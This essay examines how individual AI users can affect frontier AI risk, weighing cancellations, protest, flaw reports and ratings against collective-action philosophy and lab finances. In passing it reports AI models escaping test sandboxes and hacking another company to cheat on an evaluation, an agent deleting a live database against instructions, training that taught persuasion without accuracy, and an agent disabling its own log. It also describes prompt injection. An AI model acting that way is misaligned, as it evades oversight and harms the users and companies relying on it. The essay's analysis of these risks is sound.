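# What individual users can do to reduce frontier AI risk

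## The routes from a user's choices to frontier AI risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems companies build on them. The best-known products are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A small number of companies, called labs, train the models. Most users, paying or not, have no role inside those companies.

Users can try to reduce the risk of very large-scale harm from frontier AI by paying for a service or cancelling it, complaining in public, reporting faults, rating answers, choosing what to let the software do, and voting. Each of these acts is small and can affect the risk only indirectly. It may change a billing record, add to a training dataset or reach a legislator's inbox without having any further effect.

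### What frontier AI is, and what could go wrong

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI as the most capable models, in general or specialised fields, plus the agents and robots that run on them. Agents are AI systems that take actions, such as sending email or running code, with limited supervision. The definition sets no fixed threshold for size or computing power. What counts as frontier AI changes with technical progress and with the tools and permissions a model has, so the same model can be a modest concern in a chat window and a larger one when it has access to a company's servers.

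*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make a frontier AI system. They first train a model on enormous amounts of text, images and other data, then refine it, partly by rewarding the outputs that people prefer. They combine the model with other software to make a product (ChatGPT, for example, is a product built around the model GPT-5), release it, and keep adjusting it in response to feedback. A user's behaviour can influence the system during refinement and again after release.

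Frontier AI risk is the chance that frontier AI systems cause large-scale harm through misuse, loss of human control, or serious accident. SB 53, California's 2025 act on frontier models, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The labs list similar risks. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for example, covers cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

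Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. The most serious cases are attacks on important computer systems and the development of biological or chemical weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons.

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control extremely costly or impossible. Three conditions have to hold together. The system must have abilities that can undermine control, such as hiding what it does or copying itself to other machines. It must tend to use them, either because somebody told it to or because training left it with a goal that nobody intended. And people must deploy it with enough access and permission to do damage. Some experts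 think an outcome as bad as human extinction is plausible. Others think that AI will never develop these abilities, or that monitoring would catch the problem first.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the abilities for this. In July, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models had escaped a secure test environment and hacked into another AI company to cheat on an evaluation. The incident falls well short of the definition, but it affected a real company.

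An AI agent can cause an accident even when nobody is misusing it and it isn't pursuing a harmful goal. The World Internet Conference reports that in July 2025, an agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live business database although the user had asked it to pause changes to the code. The platform hurriedly added safeguards, including separating the databases developers experiment on from the ones customers depend on. Losing one database does limited harm, but the same sort of error in a power grid, a payment system or a hospital network could do much more, because one failure there can set off others.

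Harms to the individual user are separate from frontier risk. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *General AI security for everyday users* gives typical advice on them, which is to keep passwords, bank details and private medical information out of the chat and to check an answer before acting on it. A leak can be awful for the person concerned and still fall far below California's threshold. Bengio and colleagues left privacy, bias and copyright out of their 2026 edition to concentrate on risks that arise at the frontier.

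Some threats to individual users can also become frontier risks. In a prompt injection attack, for example, someone hides instructions in a web page or file, and an AI system reads and follows them. On one laptop, the result may be a stolen document. If an attacker used the same method to take control of thousands of agents at once, or of a single agent with authority inside a bank, it would be large-scale misuse.

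### Who makes the decisions that set the risk

AI labs make most of the decisions that affect frontier risk. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides the company's safety work into three stages. During research, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes (closed test environments). When its own staff start to use a model, it tests the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and monitors it closely. When outside customers get access, it guards against misuse and misbehaviour at scale. Customers are present only for the third stage. The July escape happened in a test environment, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) attributes the company's August pause in frontier training to an unreleased model that got out of its sandbox. Customers therefore could not have seen, rated or reported some of the year's most alarming behaviour.

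Governments can overrule a lab or slow it down. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI limited the first preview of its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess the model's capabilities. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of their hacking abilities. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the international safety report, argues that countries have a rational interest in an international agreement, as they had with nuclear weapons. Legislation still leaves much to the companies. California's lawmakers wrote in SB 53 that collective safety depends in part on frontier developers (text reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025).

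Large business customers, such as hospital chains and banks, decide where a model works, what it may access and, when they install an agent, who can stop it. Their contracts are worth far more to a lab than any private subscription. Investors decide how much a lab can spend. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. The sale set a record even though critics led by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had published a statement the day before on the risks the company was taking. The statement now has more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates.

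A private user can reach some of these people much more easily than others. The lab is the easiest to reach, since the user already has an account with it and sends it money, data or both. Elected representatives have a reason to read letters from constituents. A business customer is accessible mainly to its own clients and employees. A patient, for example, can ask what the hospital's agent is allowed to do. Investors are the hardest to reach, and for most people the practical way to influence them is through the lab's sales figures.

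People disagree about how much users' choices matter. *How can average people contribute to AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the possibility that a small group of influential people will shape the technology and that everyone else will be "mere bystanders". PauseAI, which campaigns to halt frontier development, tells readers of its *Take action* page, "Your actions matter more than you think." Neither statement is evidence. The World Internet Conference proposes to divide responsibility according to each party's actual control over models, permissions and applications. Under this proposal, the public and users would report risks and real effects and take part in discussion and oversight, but their listed responsibilities don't include withholding money or voting.

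### Six routes

A fuller list has six entries. They differ in who receives the signal and in what that recipient could do with it.

| Route | An everyday example | Who receives it | What it might change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Cancelling a monthly subscription, or moving it to another lab | The lab, and investors through its revenue | What the lab can spend, and on what |
| Public protest | Joining a demonstration outside a lab's office | The lab's leaders and staff, and the press | A policy or contract the lab would rather not defend |
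| Flaw reports | Sending the lab the log of an agent that went on deleting files after an order to stop | A safety or security team | A fix, a new safeguard, a delayed release |
| Ratings and data | Marking down an answer that flatters, or refusing to let a lab train on one's chats | The lab's training process | How later models behave |
| The way one uses AI | Letting an agent draft emails but not send them | The user, who sets the permissions | What one agent is able to do |
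| Political action | Writing to a legislator in favour of compulsory safety tests | Lawmakers and regulators | Rules that bind every lab at once |

A lab can easily count cancellations, but it is hard to tell why customers left. They may have objected to the company's safety record, found the price too high, or stopped needing the product. Protest makes the reason explicit, so people often cancel and then say why in public. A flaw report (a structured account of behaviour that breaks a safety, security or conduct policy) gives the most detail of the three. It can be effective even if only one person files it, as long as the recipient can act on it.

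Users' ratings affect risk through training, and more feedback does not always help. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was right, without making it right more often. A careless thumbs-up could therefore make a later model worse.

The way a person uses AI differs from the other routes because here the user is also a decision-maker. Bengio and colleagues name three features of a setting that affect the danger from loss of control: how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources the AI can access, and what it has authority to do. Someone who sets up an agent at home directly controls its access and authority. Care with these settings can remove only a limited amount of risk, because home systems are rarely critical.

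Much of what campaigners ask ordinary people to do doesn't at first follow any of the six routes. PauseAI suggests talking to friends, posting on social media and handing out flyers. These acts recruit others, and they affect the risk only if the recruits then do something that a decision-maker notices.

### The four questions

Any of these acts can feel worthwhile and achieve nothing, so each has to face the same test.

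1. Does the act reach someone who decides?
2. Does it change the decision?
3. Does that decision lower frontier AI risk, and not only some other harm?
4. How much of the effect is lost to offsets?

If the answer to any of the first three questions is no, the act has no effect on frontier AI risk by that route, whatever the other answers are. The answer to the last question is a matter of degree. An offset is a response by other people that cancels part of an act's effect.

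Users can easily reach decision-makers, since labs count cancellations and legislators' offices log letters. Changing a decision usually takes many people, and whether one more person makes a difference depends partly on the numbers involved. That difference is also hard to prove afterwards. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rival labs. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) lists the viral warnings from former researchers, resignations, and disclosures about agents breaking out of their sandboxes that preceded this. Most of these came from insiders or from the agents' own behaviour. Still, warnings go viral only because ordinary people share them, and nobody can say how much that influenced Altman.

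Users may also change a lab's decisions without reducing the danger. A lab that loses customers might cut its prices, make its chatbot friendlier or improve its privacy settings. Users could reasonably welcome any of these changes, but the chance of a large cyberattack or an escaped model would stay the same. The decisions that matter for frontier risk include holding back a release, strengthening the safeguards that stop models from helping people make weapons, containing models better during testing, and letting outsiders inspect them. One example is OpenAI's August decision, reported by Heath, to pause frontier training and move resources into safety, although an incident prompted it rather than customer pressure.

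Offsets are easiest to see where computing capacity is short. Siddiqui writes that in that same September, OpenAI stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro tier because demand for its Astra model was straining its computing power and it wanted to protect existing subscribers. Anyone who cancelled that week freed capacity that the remaining subscribers could use immediately. Cancelling could therefore have almost no effect on how much OpenAI's computers were used, even though the company lost the fee at least until sign-ups reopened and a new customer took the place.

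Suppose a person promises to use AI "responsibly". The U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) teaches in its training material on AI at work that users are responsible for the outcome and must watch for inaccurate information and illegal bias. The person follows this advice, checks every answer against another source and keeps bank details out of the chat. They tell nobody, keep the same subscription, ask about as many questions as before, never press a rating button and have given no agent any permissions that they could now withdraw.

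A user's promise to check AI answers for errors and bias doesn't reach anyone who makes decisions about frontier AI. The lab sees no change in the customer's behavior, so it has no reason to decide differently, and there is no effect to be offset. Even if the lab learned of the promise and built a product to suit, the likely result would be better fact-checking and less biased output. These are good, but they mostly address a different problem from catastrophic misuse or loss of control. The user does make fewer mistakes and treat others more fairly, and the habit might one day lead to more visible action. The evidence about pledges bears on whether it would. If a check turned up working instructions for a dangerous pathogen, and the user sent the conversation to the lab's safety team, that report would reach someone able to change the model.

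## Whether one person among many can make a difference

A lab with millions of customers is unlikely to change a safety policy because one of them leaves. One more person at a demonstration, or one more letter to a legislator, seems just as unlikely to have an effect. Yet if enough individuals act, the lab or the legislator may well respond. Philosophers have debated this puzzle for decades, mostly using climate change, meat and voting as examples, and their arguments apply to AI users with little change.

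### The objection that one act changes nothing

Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, surveyed the moral principles that might oblige a person to cut their own greenhouse gas emissions and found none that holds up. His main example is a Sunday drive in a gas-guzzling car, just for fun. He argues that the drive is neither necessary nor sufficient for the harm, since global warming will happen without it and the drive would do no harm if many other people weren't also burning fuel. Freiman (2023), in *Is It All For Nothing?*, compares the drive to adding a thimbleful of water to a flood, which leaves the flooded town no worse off. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018), in *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?*, defended the 2005 paper's view against several objections, including the charge that such a drive does more expected harm than good.

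A user could reason that one monthly subscription makes no difference, because the fee alone is too small to pay for training a model and the lab will go on training models without it.

Sinnott-Armstrong argues that people's real duty is to get governments to act. Freiman replies that political action by one person is usually just as futile. The chance of casting the deciding vote in a US presidential election is roughly 1 in 60 million, and a protest that influences policy would have done so with one fewer marcher. Voting well also takes effort, because the voter has to learn which policies would work. The philosopher Nefsky makes the same point about petition signatures in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*. Freiman doesn't say whether futility removes a duty, only that it removes both the personal duty and the political one, or neither. So a user who calls cancelling a subscription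 pointless and writes to a legislator instead still has to explain what one more letter adds.

*Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky, 2023) retells an even harder case, which the philosopher Derek Parfit described in 1984. Ten thousand men in a desert are in agony from thirst. Ten thousand other people can each pour a pint of water into a cart, and the water will be taken to the men and shared equally. Each pint gives each man an extra ten-thousandth of a pint, about a drop, which is too little for him to feel. No single pint seems to relieve any of the suffering, even though all the pints together would end it. A single thumbs-down among millions of ratings may be similar if it shifts a model too slightly to change any of its answers.

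### The expected-value reply

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that in many such cases, individual acts have an effect only when their total reaches a threshold that people can't see. Suppose a butcher buys chickens in crates of 25 and orders another crate each time 25 have sold. A shopper who buys one chicken has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 more and otherwise changes nothing, so the expected effect is one more chicken ordered. This holds for any crate size, so the shopper doesn't need to know it.

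The same reasoning works for cancellations.

1. Suppose a lab responds once for every 100,000 cancellations, for example by shelving one planned expansion, and ignores any smaller number.
2. A user who is thinking of leaving has no idea where the count stands. It could be anywhere between 0 and 99,999 since the last response, and each number is equally likely. The chance that this cancellation completes the set is 1 in 100,000.
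3. If it does, it triggers the whole response, which is worth 100,000 cancellations.
4. The expected effect is 1/100,000 × 100,000, or one cancellation's worth.

A customer who leaves will almost certainly change nothing, but has a small chance of changing a great deal. On average, leaving has exactly the same effect as it would if the lab adjusted its plans slightly for every customer who left.

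Kagan points out that a cancellation makes a difference if the final total is an exact multiple of 100,000, not only if it is number 100,000. If exactly 300,000 people cancel, each of them made a difference, because if any one of them had stayed, the lab would have responded twice instead of three times. If 340,000 cancel, none of them did, not even number 300,000, because the next person would have taken that place. The chance that the total is an exact multiple is still 1 in 100,000, so the answer stays the same.

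This result holds only if the response is proportional to the number of people who triggered it. A butcher has a good business reason to order about as many chickens as customers buy, but a lab has no comparable reason to match its safety spending to the number of customers it loses. If the lab's response to 100,000 cancellations is only a fifth of the proportional amount, the expected effect of one cancellation also falls to a fifth. If the lab responds only by cutting prices, the expected effect on frontier AI risk is zero.

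Kagan also argues that cases like Parfit's, in which no single contribution is ever felt, are impossible. Suppose a torture machine has 1,000 switches, and the victim feels no pain when all are off and terrible pain when all are on. If no single switch changed how the victim felt, the victim would say it didn't hurt after the first switch and would have to give the same answer after every other switch, including the last. But by then the victim is in terrible pain. Kagan concludes that at least one switch must make a felt difference, so anyone who flips a switch risks flipping that one. Nefsky (2016), in *The Problem of Collective Impact*, disagrees and holds that in some cases a single act has no chance of making a difference.

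### When the count is far from the threshold

The second step of the calculation assumes that the user knows nothing about the count. Budolfson (2018) argues in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* that people usually know something about it, and that given what they know, the chance is often far below 1/N.

In Budolfson's example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and sells the leftovers to a neighbour as fuel. If he sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next time. By the arithmetic of the butcher example, a customer who buys one shirt has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 more to be printed, so the expected effect is one shirt. But for years Richard has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 a month. The chance that this month's sales land on exactly 18,001 is so close to zero that, even multiplied by 5,000 extra shirts, the expected effect is far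 less than one shirt.

Real supply chains have slack at every stage. Some meat always goes out of date at shops and wholesalers, and this buffer absorbs one customer's decision before it affects a farm. Budolfson stresses that the buffer can be small, as long as it is reliably there. Similarly, switching off the lights at home changes the voltage on the local grid by less than a power company can measure.

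Suppose a lab reconsiders a policy only if 100,000 people cancel in one month. Suppose also that monthly cancellations follow a bell curve and fall within 10,000 of their average about two months out of three. The table shows how the expected effect of one extra cancellation depends on that average.

| Average cancellations per month | Chance that one more tips the total | Expected effect, in cancellations |
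|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 in 25,000 | 4 |
| 80,000 | 1 in 185,000 | 0.5 |
| 70,000 | 1 in 2.3 million | 0.04 |
| 60,000 | 1 in 75 million | 0.001 |
| 50,000 | 1 in 6.7 billion | 0.00001 |

Cancelling is practically useless when the usual total is half the threshold, but worth four times Kagan's estimate of 1/N when the total is close to the threshold. A user who doesn't know the usual total has to average over all these possibilities, and the high values near the threshold bring that average back to about 1/N. Kagan's estimate is therefore fair only for a user who hasn't seen the figures.

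The bell curve probably understates how often large surges happen, because customers read the same news and may leave together. Suppose the lab that usually loses 50,000 customers a month also has a 5% chance of a scandal that could put the total anywhere between 50,000 and 150,000. The chance of tipping the total rises to about 1 in 2 million. The expected effect is still only 0.05 of a cancellation, but that is thousands of times larger than in the last row of the table. If the scandal has already broken, the expected effect is back to one cancellation. A user who means to cancel in protest therefore has a good reason to do it while many others are leaving.

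Whether labs have thresholds like this at all is an empirical matter, which depends on how they earn and spend their money.

### Reasons to take part anyway

Some people think it would be wrong to buy from a harmful company even if the purchase made no difference. Budolfson gives a reason to take this view seriously, using an example in which factory farmers deliberately breed and waste more animals so that no single purchase could ever affect production. If only expected effects mattered, this extra cruelty would make it acceptable to buy their meat, which is hard to believe.

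The philosopher Christopher Kutz offers an alternative based on participation. As Nefsky describes his account, a person takes part in a collective act by intending to do their share of a joint project, and can later say "We did it". A user who joins a mass cancellation with this intention has a reason to cancel even if they expect no measurable effect.

Nefsky points out that this account leaves unclear why cancelling counts as doing one's share if it is useless to the project. Suppose two starving hikers reach a vending machine that sells granola bars at $4 each and gives no change. One passer-by puts in a $5 bill and another a $10 bill. Together, the bills buy three bars. A third passer-by has only a quarter. Putting it in would make this person a contributor of sorts, but it wouldn't buy any more food, and morality hardly demands it. If the gesture matters because it expresses solidarity,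 a user could express solidarity just as well with a banner while keeping the subscription.

Many people also feel that paying a company makes them complicit in what it does, whether or not their money makes a difference. Budolfson doubts this for supermarket meat, because a purchase that doesn't affect a farm's revenue doesn't support the farm either. This doubt is weaker for an AI subscription, because the fee goes to the lab itself. For a user who accepts the complicity argument, the reason to cancel is to avoid being a party to what the lab does, and that reason is just as strong if cancelling doesn't reduce the risk.

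Fairness gives a different reason to act. People who benefit from an effort shouldn't leave all the work to others. On this view, a user who hopes that campaigners will win stricter safety rules owes them some help, even if they would win without it. Freiman points out that if fairness creates a duty to vote, it also creates a duty to cut emissions, so it can't favour politics over private action. Freiman also cites Budolfson's suggestion that fairness may require people to contribute only once enough others are doing so. If so, a user boycotting a lab alone would wrong nobody by stopping. The political theorist Julia Maskivker, whom Freiman also discusses, argues that people should join a useful collective effort when it requires little of them, even if their own contribution changes nothing. This duty could include writing a short letter to a legislator, but it probably wouldn't require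 a freelance translator to give up a tool they rely on for their income.

Nefsky's own solution is that an act can help bring about a result without making a difference to it. According to Fanciullo's *What Is the Point of Helping?*, the act must be able to form part of the cause of the result. At the time of acting, it must also be possible both that the result will come about and that it will fail to, at least partly because too few people acted. Nefsky's example of an act that doesn't help is putting more money into a parking meter that is already paid up to the hour when parking becomes free. The driver adds to the total, but there was never any danger of a ticket for paying too little.

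By this test, a user who joins a boycott could be helping if the lab is still undecided, but not if it has already given in. Nefsky derives from this a duty to do such things often enough over time, but not on every occasion. Nefsky agrees with Sinnott-Armstrong that one particular Sunday drive isn't wrong. A user could likewise skip any given campaign, but someone who cared about the risk and skipped every campaign for years would have failed in this duty.

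Fanciullo objects with a variation on Parfit's desert in which one machine replaces the other donors and will release either 9,999 pints or none. The chance of success is the same as before. Adding a pint now seems pointless, although Nefsky's conditions still appear to hold. A defender could reply that a machine doesn't act, so there is no lack of acts to make up for. But if 9,999 separate machines each held one pint, the same reply would mean that nobody had a reason to add a pint, even if every human life were at stake. Fanciullo concludes that the chance to help without making a difference gives no reason to act.

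Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024) try to reconcile the competing views in *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*. They argue that people may take part out of fairness, solidarity or a wish to help, but that the strength of these reasons should be proportional to the expected benefits. Otherwise nobody could say which of two campaigns deserves their time. Their recommendations include organising unions, lobbying decision-makers, getting voters out in close elections and spending less time arguing with hostile strangers on social media. This seems right for AI users too. Someone who expects no measurable effect from cancelling a subscription may still have a reason to do it, particularly if they give up little. But having that reason doesn't mean that cancelling lowers frontier AI risk, and it is a weak reason to turn down something more effective.

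### Acts that one person can complete

Budolfson's objection doesn't cover acts that can help even if no one else takes part. A single donation may save the recipient's life, even though it can't end poverty.

One user can make a difference by being the first to clearly report a dangerous fault in an AI system. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the lab doesn't yet know of the fault, a 20% chance that someone competent reads the report, and a 50% chance that this person gets the fault fixed. If these chances are independent, the report has a 1% chance of leading to a fix. The numbers are invented, but having more customers doesn't by itself lower any of these chances.

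A report makes less difference if someone else would have sent the same one a little later. Nefsky describes a similar argument by Budolfson about emissions. If one car trip pushed the atmosphere over some limit, another driver would have pushed it over an instant later, so the trip changed almost nothing. When thousands of people run into a fault every day, someone will soon report it, and the first report may bring the fix forward by only a few hours. A fault that appears only in an unusual task, such as an agent switching off its own activity log during a long overnight job, could go unreported for months. Users should therefore take the most trouble to report failures that few other people are likely to see.

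Withdrawing an agent's access to a bank account doesn't depend on a crowd either.

### Tiny chances of preventing a catastrophe

When the stakes are very high, expected-value reasoning seems to imply that every user must cancel their chatbot subscription, however hopeless it looks. Suppose one cancellation has a 1 in a billion chance of preventing human extinction. With about eight billion people alive, cancelling would save eight lives on average, in return for giving up a chatbot. If future generations count as well, the argument would still hold with a far smaller chance.

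The 1 in a billion figure is the weak point. In the bell-curve example, an average of 80,000 cancellations a month gives a 1 in 185,000 chance of tipping the total. An average of 40,000 gives about 1 in 1.6 trillion, so halving one uncertain estimate makes the chance about nine million times smaller. Tipping the total also only gets the lab to reconsider a policy. The lab would still have to make a change that prevented an extinction that would otherwise have happened, and nobody has a good estimate of that chance.

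An action with a tiny chance of doing good can also have a tiny chance of doing harm. Some philosophers argue that a single car trip might set off a storm, because small disturbances can have large effects on the weather. Nefsky answers that the trip is just as likely to prevent one, so the two chances cancel out. Similarly, cancelling a subscription might prompt a lab to be more careful, or it might move money to a rival with weaker safeguards. Without evidence that the good outcome is more likely, multiplying its tiny chance by eight billion people gives no reason to act.

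The expected-value argument may also be too demanding. Nefsky compares Ms. Lavish, who drives an SUV for fun nearly every Sunday, with Ms. Green, who lives very frugally and occasionally drives to the woods for a hike. If a trip by each produces the same emissions and the same enjoyment, the argument implies that both trips are wrong or that neither is. Because the possible harm from AI includes extinction, by the same reasoning it would be wrong even to pay for one month of a chatbot to help with a sick parent's paperwork.

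A very small chance of making a difference can be worth taking. If the better candidate's victory were worth $100 to each of 330 million Americans, a vote with a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election would have an expected value of $550. Ignoring every chance below some very low limit could exclude worthwhile actions like this one. A small probability deserves attention when evidence supports it, as it does for elections, where researchers can use polls and past results to estimate the chance.

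Even if the argument is correct, it doesn't favour cancelling a subscription over other actions. Preventing extinction is worth the same whether it takes a cancelled subscription, a fault report or a new law, so the user still has to find out which has the best chance of working.

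## What paying, cancelling or switching does to an AI company

ChatGPT Plus, OpenAI's standard paid plan, costs $20 a month, or $240 a year. OpenAI was earning about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). One subscription is therefore about one 208-millionth of the company's income. By the 1/N argument, even a share that small could matter on average, but only if a lab's decisions about risk depend on its income.

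### From a monthly fee to a training run

OpenAI (2026) described its business as a flywheel when it announced a $122 billion funding round in March 2026. More computing power produces better models, which make better products, which bring in money to spend on more computing power. Subscription fees are part of that money, and most of each fee goes on costs. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 11% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary on the company's stock-market filing. At that rate, $20 of revenue leaves about $2.20 in adjusted operating profit.

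Cancelling a subscription lowers a lab's headline revenue figure faster than it lowers the lab's actual income. Labs usually quote an annualised run rate, which is the revenue from a short period scaled up to twelve months. If that period is one month, cancelling a $20-a-month subscription immediately takes $240 off the run rate, although the company has so far lost only $20. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its figure.

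Investors look at revenue when they decide what a lab is worth. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* that OpenAI is trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. That is 25 times its annualized revenue, so if investors kept to the same ratio, a subscription of $240 a year would support $6,000 of the valuation. OpenAI is selling about 1.6% of the company, so the subscription would bring in roughly $96 of investment on top of the $240 in fees.

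In practice the ratio changes, because investors are paying for growth they expect. OpenAI's run rate hardly changed in October and November and ended up about 20% below the company's internal target. The gap is around $12.5 billion, which is what 52 million Plus subscribers would pay in a year. Shares in several AI-related companies fell when the news came out. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, lost 12% in a day. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, lost 8%, though a Senate hearing with its chief executive had also unsettled investors. Slow sales worry AI investors, but if a million Plus subscribers cancelled together, OpenAI's run rate would fall by only about 0.5%.

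It is much less clear that a lab short of revenue would train less. In a memo on 3 December, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff that near-term revenue was now the company's most important measure, and that they should plan for the next six months rather than the next two years. According to Constantin, Brockman also promised to keep investing to stay at the frontier of reasoning models, so the company meant to protect frontier training. A safety project that earns nothing within six months looks easier to cut. Brockman attributed the change to the planned stock-market listing, and OpenAI may not respond the same way if customers leave in protest. Still, a user who cancels to slow down training can't assume that the lab will respond by cutting training.

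OpenAI also has $130 billion in savings, a person familiar with its finances told *Fortune*, and it expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year. At that pace the money would last almost three years without new investors. Losing a million Plus subscribers for a year would add about half a percent to the annual shortfall.

Anthropic is even better protected from a brief loss of customers. It had $131 billion on hand in October, by Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, and raised another $81 billion by selling shares in November. About 340 million people would have to pay $20 a month for a year to match that sale. The company has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, which is about twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $16.8 billion per quarter. It needs to grow very quickly to pay for this, so a long decline in demand would hurt it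 badly, while a short one would leave it with the same contracts and some spare computing capacity.

### Which labs depend on private users

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*, published in September, reports that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users. At a press briefing on 2 December, the company said it had more than 100 million paying subscribers, according to Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026). This means about one in twelve weekly users pays.

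The 100 million paying users include people on business plans, while the 50 million that OpenAI announced in February covered only individuals. OpenAI also had more than 9 million paying business users in February, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, so the paying total has grown by roughly 70% rather than doubled. The weekly count may include some people more than once. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* cites a study in which OpenAI acknowledges that multiple accounts, devices and cookies can produce duplicates.

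Businesses are becoming more important to OpenAI than private users. They supplied just over 40% of its revenue in March. *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Brockman told a conference they supplied most of it by November. Private users, including the advertising shown to them, therefore account for less than $25 billion a year. One Plus subscription is still only about one part in 100 million of that amount.

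OpenAI is nonetheless the large lab that depends most on consumers. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Anthropic got about 80% of its revenue from business customers. Google and Meta depend on consumer payments least, because they can fund AI from their advertising income. Google could keep training models with its search revenue even if every individual Gemini subscriber cancelled.

A private user can have more influence at work. OpenAI told its investors that people who know ChatGPT from home bring it into the workplace, and called its consumer business the "front door" to company sales. Someone who persuades an employer not to renew 200 paid accounts costs the lab at least as much revenue as 200 private customers cancelling at the same price. Employers also tend to question suppliers before signing, so the lab is more likely to learn why it lost the sale.

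### How much other customers cancel out

Economists have studied offsets most carefully for food. When one person stops buying beef, demand falls and the price drops very slightly. Other shoppers then buy a little more, so production falls by less than the amount the first person gave up. In *Compassion, by the Pound* (2011), the agricultural economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk estimated how much production ultimately falls for each pound or egg a consumer gives up.

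| Product | Fall in production for each unit given up |
|---|---|
| Eggs | 0.91 |
| Chicken | 0.76 |
| Pork | 0.74 |
| Beef | 0.68 |
| Milk | 0.56 |

How much production falls when you stop buying something depends on how strongly producers and other buyers react to price. If a 1% change in price changes the amount supplied by *s*% and the amount other people buy by *d*%, then giving up one unit lowers production by *s*/(*s* + *d*) of a unit. With *s* = 2 and *d* = 1, production falls by two thirds of a unit. If producers can't adjust at all, *s* is zero, and other buyers take up the whole unit you gave up.

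In the short run, computing power is close to this last case, because a lab can't send back a data centre when some customers leave. The lab uses the spare capacity to raise usage limits, offer new features or give its researchers more computing time. The price of Plus doesn't drop to attract new buyers, as the price of beef would.

In December, OpenAI used some freed capacity to give everyone on its $20 plan access to Dots, Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Dots are personal agents that can browse, send email and buy things, and they use so much computing power that OpenAI at first kept them for customers on more expensive plans. It then developed models that do the same tasks more cheaply. One of them, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks. The capacity came from better software rather than cancellations, but there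 is no obvious reason why a lab would leave capacity freed by cancellations unused.

Over several years the offset should be smaller. Labs order chips and data centres based on expected demand, so a lasting fall in demand could lead to fewer orders. For AI, then, *s* is near zero over a month and much larger over five years. A subscriber who cancels for one month probably has almost no effect on how much computing power exists, but one who stays away for years has a better chance of reducing it if enough others do too.

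A lab may use spare capacity for training. If it has plenty of cash but too few chips, a customer who asks a chatbot hundreds of long questions a day might slow research more by staying than by leaving. Running up costs on purpose, as some users conclude they should, is a poor plan because heavy use also raises the demand figures that a lab shows investors when it wants to build another data centre.

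Many people who stop paying stay on the free version, which costs the lab money to run and earns very little. OpenAI's advertising pilot reached an annual rate of $100 million in under six weeks in early 2026. That is about 11 cents a year for each of its 900 million weekly users at the time, although the pilot presumably reached only some of them. Advertising has grown since. Free users also give the lab chats it may be able to train on, and they make its growth figures look better.

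Growth in free users seems to matter less to OpenAI than it did. In the December memo, Brockman called weekly users a "proxy metric" that needs another step before it turns into revenue. OpenAI still wants more of them, but by this reasoning it loses very little when a free user who would never have paid or clicked on an advertisement leaves. A Plus subscriber who moves to the free version does most of the financial damage they would do by leaving altogether.

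### Quitting, downgrading and switching

The user's next choice of product determines whether the money leaves the industry or only changes hands.

| What a Plus subscriber does | Effect on OpenAI | Effect on other labs | Yearly revenue of all labs together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves to free ChatGPT | Loses the fee, keeps a weekly user | None | Falls by $240 |
| Stops using chatbots | Loses the fee and the user | None | Falls by $240 |
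| Moves to a $20 plan at a rival | Loses the fee, and perhaps the user | The rival gains a paying customer | Stays the same |

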